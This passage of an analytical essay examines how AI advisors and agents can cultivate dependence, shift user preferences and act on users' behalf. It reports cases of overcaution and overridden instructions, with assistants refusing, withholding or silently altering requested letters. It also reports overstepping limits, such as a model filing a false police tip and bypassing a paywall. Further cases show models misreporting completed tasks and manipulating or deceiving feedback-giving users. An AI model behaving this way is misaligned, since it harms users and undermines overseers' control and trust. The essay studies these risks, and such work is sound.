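A hypothetical saver could have earned £100 in interest without an advisor. After months of advice, their money is in accounts that would earn only £90 even if they took back full control today, so past steering has cost them £10. They also follow some advice without checking it, and the worst possible advice would reduce their interest to £75, a lost guarantee of £15. The advice they actually receive puts them on course for £85, so the advisor gets a credit of £10 for doing better than the worst case. The total loss is £10 + £15 − £10 = £15.

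A safeguard may reduce one part without reducing the other. Capping e limits the lost guarantee, but small pushes can still add up. Oberman gives an example with a good state and a bad state, in which nobody can leave the bad one. If an advisor controls only 5% of a person's behaviour but always pushes towards the bad state, the person has a 92% chance of being there after 50 rounds. Resetting their reliance on the advisor at that point would not get them out.

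### What the model leaves out

In the recursion, reliance depends on how strongly the messages cultivate it, not on whether the advice is good. Oberman chose this deliberately to get worst-case guarantees. Real drivers may stop trusting the app if they end up in a field, and a model in which failures reduce trust can lead to different conclusions. In the worked example, both the plain answer and the cultivating one also recommend the easy task. The harm therefore comes partly from an assumption about what the advisor recommends, while the theorem explains only why reliance grows.

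The person in the model either follows the advice or does what they would have done anyway, but real people often use advice to form a plan of their own. For example, a driver may infer from an unusual detour that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. Oberman shows that a person who can learn from messages can guarantee at least as much as one who can't, so his figures may overstate the learner's loss. Both kinds of person are equally powerless once e reaches 1, and he leaves open whether the learner's guarantee falls steadily as e rises to 1.

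Loss of skill has the opposite effect. The model's baseline is how well the person could manage alone at the start, and the model assumes that this ability never declines. A driver who has not read a map for five years may have e reset to zero and still get lost. Oberman acknowledges this and notes that neither a cap nor a reset would prevent it.

In the model, e describes the person, not the software, which is the most important point for separating the effect of memory from that of repeated use. Oberman concludes that "the dangerous capability is not intelligence; it is persistence", and he describes a reset as a memory wipe. But wiping an assistant's notes does not change its user's habits, so e stays the same. Persistent memory could strengthen the effect, for instance if personal details made cultivating messages more effective, but the model has no term for stored information.

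### When preferences change too

Oberman also holds the person's goals fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, studied what happens when an AI system can change those goals. In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. He hates the first one and rates it −100, but it converts him, and he rates each later one +100. A system that maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives at the time will convert him whenever the interaction lasts at least three rounds.

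Carroll and colleagues proved a more general result for a person with two possible sets of preferences, where the change from one to the other is permanent. If the system can earn a higher average reward after the change than it ever could before, changing the person is the best strategy over a long enough period. The reasoning is the same as Oberman's, since a benefit that continues indefinitely eventually outweighs a one-time loss.

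However, they found that planning further ahead can also remove a reason to manipulate. Clickbait gets a click today but makes the reader trust the site less tomorrow. A recommender that optimizes only for the next click will show it, while one that plans further ahead will avoid it. This was one reason YouTube tried longer horizons. Oberman's model excludes such cases because cultivation in the model always lowers approval now and raises it later, whereas clickbait does the reverse.

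A long relationship gives a system more reason to manipulate users only if they don't eventually notice and mind. Oberman's assumption that they won't seems more plausible for dependence than for crude tricks like clickbait. People notice clickbait fairly quickly, but a gradual loss of independence is harder to spot, especially if each answer is useful.

Telling a system to respect the user's preferences isn't enough, because preferences can change and it is unclear which ones should count. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later asks it for fast food. They compare eight objectives, including serving a person's original wishes and serving their final ones. Each either rewards some unwanted influence or is so cautious that the system might do nothing.

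### Whether training rewards patience

Oberman's result requires an advisor whose reward depends on approval many rounds later. A chatbot trained to win approval for one reply at a time has g = 0, so it would never cultivate. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that this short-sightedness is easy to lose by accident.

Krueger and colleagues use the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for an algorithm changing the data it later receives. For example, a news site's software can predict clicks better by learning what its readers like, or by driving away the readers who are hard to predict. To test when programs exploit such effects, the researchers built a small game in which one move loses half a point now and adds a full point in the next round. A program that learns only from the current round's score should never make that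 move, and with ordinary training the programs almost never did.

The researchers then trained many programs side by side, and at intervals replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Programs that happened to invest in the future scored better by the time of each comparison, so the process copied them. Many populations ended up investing heavily, although each program learned only from its current score. In a simulated news service, the same selection process made predictions accurate sooner and made readers' interests drift faster and further.

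Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this by rotating the programs between copies of the environment, so that no program would benefit from its own investments. That worked well in the small tests but not in the news simulation. The researchers built influence on readers into the simulation, so its results show how selection can amplify that influence but are little evidence of how strong it is in real life.

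Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to tell users that their booking had succeeded. When the researchers filtered out harmful conversations during training, it learned to talk users out of the trip instead. In therapy-style chats, it encouraged drug use and violence if the user seemed likely to reward it. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were open to such encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and behaved normally with everyone else.

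These conversations lasted only one or two turns, so the manipulation did not require a long relationship. Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harm, though they attributed this to unstable training. In Oberman's terms, c was zero or negative, because the simulated users liked the harmful messages immediately. His patience threshold matters only for dependence that users would not reward immediately.

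Simulated users may also be a poor guide to real ones. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared the two and measured sycophancy, meaning agreement or flattery at the expense of accuracy or good judgement. In conversations with real people, the user's sycophancy and the model's increased each other. With simulated users, the model's sycophancy still increased the user's, but the user's sycophancy reduced the model's. Experiments with simulated users could therefore miss a feedback loop that occurs in real conversations.

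### What companies have trained on

Real users seem to approve of some exchanges that could weaken their independence. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found that those with greater potential for disempowerment received higher approval ratings. Fewer than one conversation in a thousand had severe potential for disempowerment. The correlation fits Oberman's assumption that reliant users give more generous ratings, but it would also arise if people enjoy flattery. In that case, training on single replies would be enough to produce the problem.

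Meta trained a version of Llama to earn more heart emojis from users of its chatbot (Han, Chen and colleagues, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, 2025). The researchers chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. In a live test, the most heavily trained version received 28% more hearts than the baseline, while its helpfulness score fell by 16%.

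The trained model was more cheerful, but it was also more likely to try to end conversations. The share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and it asked about half as many follow-up questions. Users often give a heart when they sign off, so the model learned to say goodbye. This behaviour seems unlikely to build a lasting relationship, and it suggests that the training rewarded immediate approval and little else. Han and colleagues listed retention and trust among the signals they might optimise in future, but cautioned that very long-term signals are much harder to model.

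A second Meta project comes closer to the selection process that Krueger and colleagues warned about. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 versions of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained each version on single replies, using fixed conversation histories, but after the public launch they tested each new version on real users for seven days and measured how often and how much people used it. Seven of the eight versions tested this way increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in how often people used the model and up to 19.4% in how much they used it.

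Choosing versions by a week of engagement can favour habits that raise engagement over the week, even if no single training step optimises over that long a period. Meta's selection was much weaker than that in Krueger's experiments, because Meta compared a handful of versions and did not breed a population. Higher engagement also doesn't necessarily mean greater reliance. The later versions were much better at following instructions, which alone could explain why people chatted more.

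Other researchers are developing ways to train over longer periods. *UserRL* (2025) found that scoring whole conversations worked better than scoring each turn separately. *MultiSessionCollab* (2026) trained models to write more useful notes on users' preferences and tested the models over 20 sessions. Both used simulated users. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) used real people's long-term chat histories and written feedback, and recommended that deployed models keep learning from their users.

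All three aim to make models more helpful, and none rewards a model for keeping one user's approval over months. But they make it more practical to train a model that way. A company that used similar methods to maximise retention would give its model something close to the patience in Oberman's example, whether or not anyone intended the model to make people dependent.

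## The case that acting for the user changes more than remembering does

The advisor in Oberman's model can do harm only through a person who follows its advice, and it needs many rounds to build up that reliance. A system with authority to act can do harm without it. If a saver with £20,000 gives an assistant their bank login in the morning, it can move all the money that afternoon, even if they have never taken its advice. This is the main reason to think that delegated action changes the risk more than memory does.

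### Removing the person from the chain

Bad advice causes harm only if someone carries it out, whereas a bad action causes harm unless someone stops it. Let p be the chance that the system gets a decision wrong, f the chance that the user follows its advice, and s the chance that somebody stops an action in time:

chance of harm from advice = p × f

chance of harm from action = p × (1 − s)

Suppose the system makes a mistake in 2% of decisions (p) and the user follows a quarter of its advice, good or bad (f). The adviser then causes harm in 0.5% of decisions. If the user instead stops a quarter of an agent's mistakes (s), the agent causes harm in 1.5% of decisions. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why attention matters. When a user pays no attention, f and s both fall to zero, so advice has no effect and every mistaken action goes ahead.

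A confirmation prompt partly reverses this, because an action that waits for approval doesn't happen if the user ignores it. But approving a transfer takes less thought than making one. An agent may show the saver a single button, while a saver who moves the money themselves has to log in, choose the account and scroll past the notice about the withdrawal penalty, and any of those steps might remind them of the car.

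The difference in risk between advice and action shrinks as users rely more on the system. For a user who follows every recommendation, f is 1, and the advisor is as dangerous as an unsupervised agent. Authority to act therefore adds the most risk for a new or sceptical user, whom Oberman's advisor could barely affect.

Chan, Salganik and colleagues made an early version of this argument in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023), soon after ChatGPT gained plug-ins for other services. They use "directness of impact" to mean how far a system affects the world without a person stepping in. In their view, it is one of four features that make a system more agentic, especially in combination. The others are how far the system can reach a goal without being told how, how far it behaves as if pursuing a measurable objective, and how far it plans ahead. For example, a saver who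 tells an agent to put money wherever it earns most gives it an objective but no method. Memory isn't one of the four, although a system that follows a plan for months needs some record of it.

A person compiling a literature review with a search engine, for example, chooses which papers to open, reads them and decides which ones matter. A more agentic system takes the topic and returns the finished review, so the user no longer has to judge each paper but also loses the opportunity to do so.

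### How much control people hand over

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that risks to people increase with the control they cede to a system. The researchers, who work at the AI company Hugging Face, collected claims about agents from research, industry surveys, marketing and news. They sorted the claims by the value at stake, such as privacy or accuracy, and asked how each value fares as the model controls more of the program. Their scale has five levels, which might look like this for the saver:

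| Level | What the model decides | Savings example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | The program displays the model's advice |
| Router | Which prepared path the program takes | The model picks the savings page or the debt page |
| Tool call | Which function to run, and with what details | The model requests a transfer of £5,000 to a named account |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, and when to stop | The model compares accounts, opens one and moves the money |
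| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | The model writes its own program for moving money between banks |

When a simple processor is inaccurate, it produces a wrong sentence. At the third level of autonomy, the same inaccuracy can make the system choose the wrong tool, and at the fourth, later steps build on the mistake. Mitchell and colleagues found that privacy, safety and security risks all rise with the level of autonomy. Some benefits rise too, including how much the system can help.

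Mitchell and colleagues accept agents that leave people some control, but oppose those at the top level of autonomy, which could override it. Below that level, developers write the functions that the model can use, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes and runs its own code may find a way around such a block that nobody foresaw.

Mitchell and colleagues reason about published claims and did not measure how often agents at each level cause harm. Their scale also leaves out what a system can access, which is why Zhu and Cai object to any single scale of autonomy. A coding agent in a sealed test environment belongs at the highest level, yet it can do less damage than a third-level system with a bank login. Mitchell and colleagues' own example, an agent that could drain a bank account, depends on the agent having access to the account. Their claim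 that risk rises as people cede control is convincing if "control" includes permissions as well as decisions.

A live test also showed agents doing less than they could. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave AI agents persistent memory, email accounts and the ability to run code, then invited twenty researchers to probe them for two weeks in February 2026. These agents would rank at or near the top of the table, yet they rarely started anything themselves and kept asking their owners for detailed instructions.

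### What a standing permission allows

The same test shows that an agent's permission to act can remain after it has done what its owner wanted. An owner told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, and it kept replying to messages it had already answered because nobody had said when to stop. The owner wanted the first reply, but the permission also covered the later ones. By default, the software also woke each agent every 30 minutes to look for anything that needed attention.

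Some actions are also hard to reverse. A researcher asked Ash, an agent that belonged to someone else, to keep a fictional password secret, then pressed it to delete the email that contained the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it suggested resetting the whole email account. It asked the researcher to confirm, and she approved twice. Ash then reset the account and lost access to its mail, without reliably checking that the secret was gone. Asking for confirmation provided no protection because the researcher had no authority over the owner's account.

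Shapira and colleagues were looking for weaknesses, and they ignored the software's security advice against letting untrusted people talk to an agent. Their cases show that such failures can happen, but not how often they happen in ordinary use.

An agent can also take more actions than anyone can review. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, mostly from testing and training, for signs that models had reached the internet. Software flagged 9.2 million of them, and Anthropic used Claude to review those. A person who spent one minute on each flagged transcript and worked 1,800 hours a year would need about 85 years to read them all. An earlier search of 141,000 transcripts had missed a batch that contained another incident. Anthropic found that batch only while assembling material for METR, an outside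 evaluator.

Reading every action might not be enough to catch harm. Chan and colleagues warn that decisions that each look unimportant can add up to large, lasting harm. They cite evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States. A reviewer who checked one rent at a time might have seen nothing unusual. An explanation of a single decision may also fail to reveal the plan behind a series of them.

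Finally, a system that acts comes into contact with other people's accounts and with outsiders. Mitchell and colleagues note that an agent working through the same screens a person uses can use a stored credit card or post under its user's name without triggering a warning, because its actions look like the user's own. Outsiders can also hijack an agent by giving it malicious instructions, such as to send them confidential files.

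### A false tip to the police

A test at Anthropic shows how an ordinary error can have larger effects when an AI system is able to act. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude did things on real websites that it should not have done. In one, the company had Claude Haiku 4.5 open random webpages, invent an example task for each and carry it out. The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). They did not prohibit submitting forms.

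On 18 July the model opened a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. It filled in the tip form, claiming to recall someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the website gave no description of the killer. The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody passed it on for investigation.

Language models often make things up. In a chat window, a tester could have ignored this invention, but once submitted through the form, it became a false witness statement in police records. The model did not need months of notes or anyone's trust, and it did not have to persuade a person to send the tip. The case therefore separates the effect of action from the effects of memory and repeated use unusually well.

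Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

In other cases, the model crossed boundaries while doing a task. Anderson (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* that a model submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before that step. Kanchwala reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Paywall To Pull Georgia Vote-Count Data Without Authorisation* that Claude requested an access token and used it to get Georgia vote counts that are normally sold. Claude did not access or change any voter registration records.

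Anthropic judged that all these cases had minimal real-world impact, but it turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked. The false tip is weak evidence of how often such errors occur in normal use, because a model that invents its own tasks on random websites has far looser instructions than a typical customer's assistant.

### Assistants that resist a change of mind

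An agent can also be wrong about its user. In *When History Overrides Intent* (2026), Wei Yang of the China Europe International Business School studied assistants that let their picture of a user, formed from what the user said or did in earlier exchanges, override what the user asks for now. Yang calls this relational schema lock-in and contrasts it with sycophancy, in which an assistant gives too much weight to what the user says now.

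The first of Yang's three studies searched Reddit, Hacker News, app reviews and the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu for complaints and found 118 relevant reports. In one, a user asked for "one last" image prompt. The assistant listed the images they had tried that day, pointed out that they had already announced several final attempts, accused them of procrastinating and refused. Another assistant declined an unrelated technical request, citing a remark about poor sleep.

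One programmer, by contrast, was delighted by a similar refusal. At the start of a project, they had told an assistant not to write complete code, because they wanted to learn. When they later asked for some anyway, the assistant held them to the rule. Yang distinguishes this case because the programmer had authorised the assistant to enforce the rule, whereas the other assistants relied on their own interpretation of the user. The reports cannot show how common either kind of refusal is, since people post about what annoys or impresses them.

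The second study tested six models in controlled conversations. Each model spent ten rounds advising a simulated executive who had removed a senior employee, Alex, four months earlier. In some runs the executive stood by the decision, in others they wavered, and in the rest they came to regret it. The executive then reversed course without giving a reason. An executive who had stood by the decision or wavered asked for a letter offering Alex the job back, and one who had come to regret it asked for an announcement ruling out Alex's return.

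In another test, a founder discussed taking a company public, decided during the conversation to keep it private, and asked for an email telling the board. Some models instead wrote an email announcing a pause or delay.

| Model | Alex: wrote the message (of 45) | Alex: messages with unrequested changes | Company: wrote the email as asked (of 15) | Company: changed the decision | Company: withheld the email |
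|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 26 | 9 of 26 | 0 | 1 | 14 |
| GLM-5 | 34 | 13 of 34 | 7 | 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 44 | 29 of 44 | 1 | 3 | 11 |
| Gemini 3.1-Pro | 44 | 8 of 44 | 1 | 11 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 (Alex), GPT-5.4 (company) | 45 | 9 of 45 | 0 | 13 | 2 |

The models that wrote nearly every message about Alex did not always follow the request. DeepSeek's letters often included an apology or self-criticism that the executive had not asked for. In the company test, only 9 of 90 responses carried out the founder's decision.

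To check whether the requests about Alex caused the refusals on their own, Yang gave the requests to five of the six models with no earlier conversation. The models wrote the message all 130 times, so the refusals must have come from the preceding conversation. It is less clear that the models refused because they had formed a picture of the user. A request that contradicts ten rounds of discussion may look like a mistake, and a human assistant might question it too. Kimi and GLM also resisted bringing Alex back much more than they resisted closing the door, which suggests the decision itself also affected their responses.

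Yang then invited each model to say what else the executive should hear. In 268 of 270 cases, the model offered an opinion based on the earlier conversation. GPT-5.5, which had already written all 45 messages, did so every time. The models were therefore about equally able to form an opinion from the history, but differed in whether they let it interfere with the task. This supports the view that control over the action matters more than the stored information, though both contributed, since the conversation gave the models a reason to interfere and they could act on it when writing the message.

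All this history was in one long conversation. Yang says the results may also apply to memory carried between sessions, but did not test that.

### What happened when people sent the letters

The third study examined how people respond when an assistant resists their instruction or quietly changes it. Yang recruited 360 American adults through Prolific, a site for paid research participants. Each managed a fictional $10,000 investment in a startup, chose their main reasons for supporting it, and worked with an AI assistant on a letter recommending it to six potential investors. Later in the story, the lead investor withdrew $6,000. All the participants then chose to withdraw completely, signed a statement explaining why, and told the assistant to prepare a cancellation letter.

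Yang wrote all the assistant's replies in advance and randomly assigned participants to one of six responses. Yang measured whether participants sent any letter and whether the letter achieved faithful enactment, meaning that the completed action carried out the user's instructions.

| Assistant's response to the request | People | Sent a letter | Faithful enactment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance: wrote the cancellation letter | 60 | 88.3% | 88.3% |
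| Soft resistance: questioned the decision, citing the person's own top reason for investing | 62 | 46.8% | 46.8% |
| Neutral challenge: questioned the decision without citing anything specific | 60 | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| Consent: asked whether the person wanted its view or wanted to proceed | 61 | 60.7% | 60.7% |
| Hard resistance: openly opposed going ahead, citing their shared history | 57 | 59.6% | 59.6% |
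| Substitution: wrote a letter suspending the investment, without saying so | 60 | 86.7% | 11.7% |

Under substitution, 45 of the 60 participants (75.0%) sent the assistant's suspension letter. Seven sent a cancellation letter and eight sent nothing. To get the right letter, participants had to point out that it should announce their exit. If they asked only for a change of tone or wording, the assistant returned a revised letter that still suspended the investment.

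Open resistance and silent substitution have opposite effects because they interrupt the task at different points. An assistant that objects reveals the disagreement and leaves the decision to the participant, who has to repeat the instruction. Many participants didn't, but everyone who did and then sent a letter sent the right one. An assistant that silently substitutes doesn't prompt that decision. The participant sees a finished letter of the kind they asked for, and the easiest response is to approve it. They can discover the change only by comparing the letter with their instruction.

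Participants' ratings of the assistant fit this explanation. When they rated on a seven-point scale whether it had questioned their decision, substitution averaged 2.57 and compliance 2.52, while the other four responses averaged between 4.02 and 5.00. A company that tracked completed tasks would also see little wrong, because the sending rates for substitution and compliance were almost identical.

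Citing the shared history made no detectable difference. The letter was sent 8.2 percentage points less often under soft resistance than under the neutral challenge, with a 95% confidence interval from 25.0 points less to 9.3 points more. Changing the letter cut faithful enactment by 77 points compared with compliance. This suggests that control over the letter mattered more than reminding people of their past, although the interval is wide and the experiment did not compare memory with action directly.

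The number of people who sent a letter they did not want is less clear. Of the 45 who sent the suspension letter, 11 later said that their final wish was to cancel, and the other 34 said they preferred suspension. But Yang asked only after they had sent the letter, so they may have changed their minds before sending it or adjusted their views to fit what they had done.

Preferences were unstable even when the assistant complied. In that group, 26 of 60 people ended up preferring suspension. Only seven sent no letter, so at least 19 sent a cancellation and then said they would rather suspend. A letter can therefore differ from its sender's final wish even without substitution. Comparing the letter with the instruction gives a clearer result, because every participant had asked to cancel.

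The study has one author and tests one scenario with imaginary money. Yang also scripted the substitution, so the 75.0% measures how people respond to an altered letter, not how often assistants alter letters. In the four conditions with low sending rates, the assistant's first reply contained no draft, so part of the drop may come from the extra step. Yang excluded 125 people who took part during a technical problem on the recruitment platform. Including them hardly changes the substitution result: 87.5% sent a letter and 11.2% sent the right one. Yang registered the design in advance, but the supporting materials are still under embargo, which makes the work harder to check.

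Participants in this experiment still had to approve the letter. An agent allowed to send email without approval could have sent the suspension letter for all 60 people in the substitution group, including the eight who sent nothing and the seven who sent a cancellation.

### Whether mistaken actions are easier to find

The best reply to this case is that people can check the results of actions but may never trace the effects of bad advice. A bank statement shows a transfer, and a sent folder shows a letter. Anthropic could establish what its model told the Philadelphia police and when. Suppose a chatbot had instead told a real witness that the police would not be interested in hearing from them, and the witness had stayed home. The chat log might contain the advice, but no police record would show the missing tip.

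Some actions are especially easy to check. Zhu and Cai point out that when an agent uses a structured tool, the service can confirm who is making the request, reject invalid details and keep a record. They add that a narrow coding agent may be easier to verify than a stronger general model that clicks through an account, because people can test the code and see exactly what changed. In their view, evidence of what a model did has to come from something other than the model's own description.

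In several cases, agents in the live test reported that they had completed a task when the state of the system showed they had not. One said it had deleted confidential information that was still accessible. An owner who relied on these reports would have been worse informed than one who had received none.

A record also helps only if someone examines it in time. The false tip sat in Anthropic's logs for more than two months. In Yang's experiment, the people who had asked for the letter had the altered version on the screen in front of them, and most sent it anyway. Even when someone finds a mistake, they can't always undo it. The saver would still have to pay the bank's withdrawal penalty.

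Still, the reply exposes a bias in the evidence. Investigators can search logs for forms an agent should not have submitted, but they have no similar way to find pensions that people cancelled after talking to a chatbot. Known incidents will therefore tend to make action look more harmful than advice, even if advice does more damage in total. Speed and reach are stronger grounds for treating action as the larger change, since an agent can harm a stranger on its first day without persuading anyone.

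## The case that growing delegation reflects earned trust

Few people let an AI agent act without approval at first. They try it on something small, look at the result, and let it do more if the result is good. A saver might approve every transfer for three months, find no mistakes, and then let the agent move up to £500 at a time without asking. If it later sends money to the wrong account, the saver goes back to approving each transfer. On this view, growing delegation is mostly a sign that the system works, and users take authority back when it stops working.

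People also supervise differently as they gain experience. Those who approve each step rarely need to interrupt, because they can refuse the next one, while those who let the agent run have to watch for trouble and step in. A fall in approvals therefore doesn't show that people have stopped paying attention.

### When trust matches performance

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, reviewed research on why people rely on automated systems too much or too little. They argue that trust guides how much people rely on a complex system because few users can fully understand one. Kraus et al. (2019), in *The more you know*, describe trust as calibrated when people neither rely on automation inappropriately (misuse) nor reject automation that would have helped (disuse).

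People often use automation less than they should. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) studied people who could use either a statistical algorithm or a human forecaster. After seeing both make the same mistake, people lost confidence in the algorithm faster. Many avoided it even when they had seen it outperform the human. If people lose confidence in machines this easily, an agent that keeps its users after several visible errors is probably useful, and too little delegation is a greater danger than too much.

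However, a sense of control can overcome this aversion. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, the same researchers found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it, even slightly. Users may therefore accept an agent with an edit box and a stop button partly because they feel in charge, even though a slight edit may do little to correct a serious error.

### How beliefs follow results

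*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) measured how quickly trust responds to success and failure. In the study, 240 American adults worked with a simulated assistant on checking grammar, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. The assistant was scripted to be right on 30% of grammar items, 60% of travel items and 90% of picture items. Each task had ten items, and for each one participants chose whether to answer it themselves or delegate it to the AI. They then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, and estimated how likely the AI was to get the next item right.

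Biswas and colleagues compared these estimates with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. In this setting it gives:

change in belief = (outcome − current belief) / (n + t)

The outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, t is the number of answers seen so far, and n is the weight of the person's initial belief, counted in imaginary earlier answers. Suppose someone starts out 70% confident, with n = 9. A wrong first answer should lower their confidence by 7 points, while a correct one should raise it by only 3. An error is more surprising when expectations are high, so a sharp loss of trust after one is not always algorithm aversion.

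Participants moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as the formula recommends. They delegated more when they thought the AI was accurate and less when they were confident in their own ability. They generally delegated least on grammar, where the AI was worst. This supports the idea that people extend authority in response to results, but slow updating also means they will be slow to withdraw it if a system gets worse. The main estimate pools successes and failures, so it doesn't show whether failures had the outsized effect that Dietvorst and colleagues found.

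Trust also carried over between unrelated tasks. When a participant's belief in the AI was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their starting belief in the next was about 3 points higher. Some carry-over is reasonable because the same system does both tasks, but in the experiment, accuracy on one task did not predict accuracy on the next. Similarly, people may give an assistant authority over their savings because it books restaurants well, even though it hasn't shown that it can manage money.

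Participants learned the correct answer immediately after every item, including those they had done themselves. A saver, by contrast, may not find out for a year whether an agent chose the right account.

### What programmers let Claude Code do

Much of the evidence from real use comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which edits files and runs commands. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reported that users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval, which lets the agent work without asking permission, in about 20% of sessions. Users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

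More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it. Anthropic concluded that people move from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in. The most common reason for interrupting, in 32% of cases, was to correct Claude or supply missing technical context, which suggests that those users were following what it did.

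The longest turns also grew between October 2025 and January 2026, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was steady and did not jump when new models came out, so Anthropic thinks growing trust may be part of the cause. However, the median turn stayed at around 45 seconds, and the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, as the number of users doubled.

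Data from Anthropic's own staff provide better evidence, because the company also measured their results. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. However, Claude judged both difficulty and success, and Anthropic's staff may be unusually good at using the company's own agent.

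Later data suggest that users delegate some kinds of decisions much more readily than others. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions up to April. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Each instruction from an apparent expert led to about 12 actions by Claude, compared with five for a novice. If people delegated mainly out of helplessness, novices would probably hand over more.

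One engineer described in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* lets the agent work without step-by-step approval on all his own code, but reviews each step when the work affects other teams. Anthropic chose this example to promote its product, but it illustrates the selective delegation that the earned-trust view predicts.

### Other explanations for the trend

The increase from 20% to 40% could occur without individuals changing their behaviour, because many new users never reach 750 sessions. Suppose 100 people sign up, of whom 20 always use auto-approval and 80 never do. If 10 of the first group and 15 of the second stay for 750 sessions, the rate among those who remain is 40%. The auto-approval data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the data five months later. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day,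 so they were probably not typical users.

People who quit after a bad experience have withdrawn their trust, as the view predicts, but they also drop out of the data. The later study provides only weak evidence about who leaves. Apparent novices abandoned 19% of their sessions that ran into trouble, compared with 5–7% for everyone else, but people who abandon a session may still keep using the product.

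Default settings also matter, because Claude Code at the time asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. Some people may have wanted auto-approval from the start and taken a while to turn it on. The default may also explain some of the rise in interruptions, since users who have turned off approval prompts can no longer stop the agent by refusing one. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without interrupting. The interruption rate can't show whether that is too many, because it doesn't measure how many turns needed correction.

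Oversight also seems to decrease as tasks get harder. Among outside developers who build on Anthropic's models, people had some involvement in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex. Approving every step is impractical when a task has hundreds of them, so people may give an agent more freedom on long tasks whether or not it has done well before.

Code is also easier to check than most work, and Anthropic acknowledges that trust may develop more slowly in law, medicine or finance, where checking an answer can take a lot of effort. Even in programming, tests catch faulty code more reliably than they catch the side effects of an agent's actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that misread an instruction and deleted branches of code from a remote server, and another that tried to alter a live database.

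### What a 97% approval rate means

People who leave the prompts on may still approve requests without reading them. Anthropic reported in that article that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%. The two figures may cover different periods or use different counting methods, so they don't establish that the approval rate has risen.

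A high approval rate alone doesn't show whether people review requests carefully. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 97, so whether people refuse the other three matters more than the overall rate. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, so they may be saving their attention for the decisions that matter most.

In an Anthropic experiment, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. An automated program that reviews commands blocked it in 937 of the same 1,053 cases. The programmer Simon Willison noted that the program would still have let the command through in the other 11%.

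The testers had none of their own work to lose, so they may have been less careful than real users. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to make automatic review the default. But testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. That decline is harder to dismiss, because the stakes were low throughout.

After an agent has made 50 harmless requests, a person can reasonably expect the next one to be harmless too. Earned trust would therefore lead them to check requests less carefully. But even if their trust matches the agent's average reliability, checking less carefully can let a rare dangerous command through.

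Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans have used automatic review unless the user had chosen another setting. Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, reports that its own automatic review interrupts users in only about 7% of chats. A change of default like Claude Code's can sharply increase delegation even if nobody's trust has changed.

### The Confidence Game

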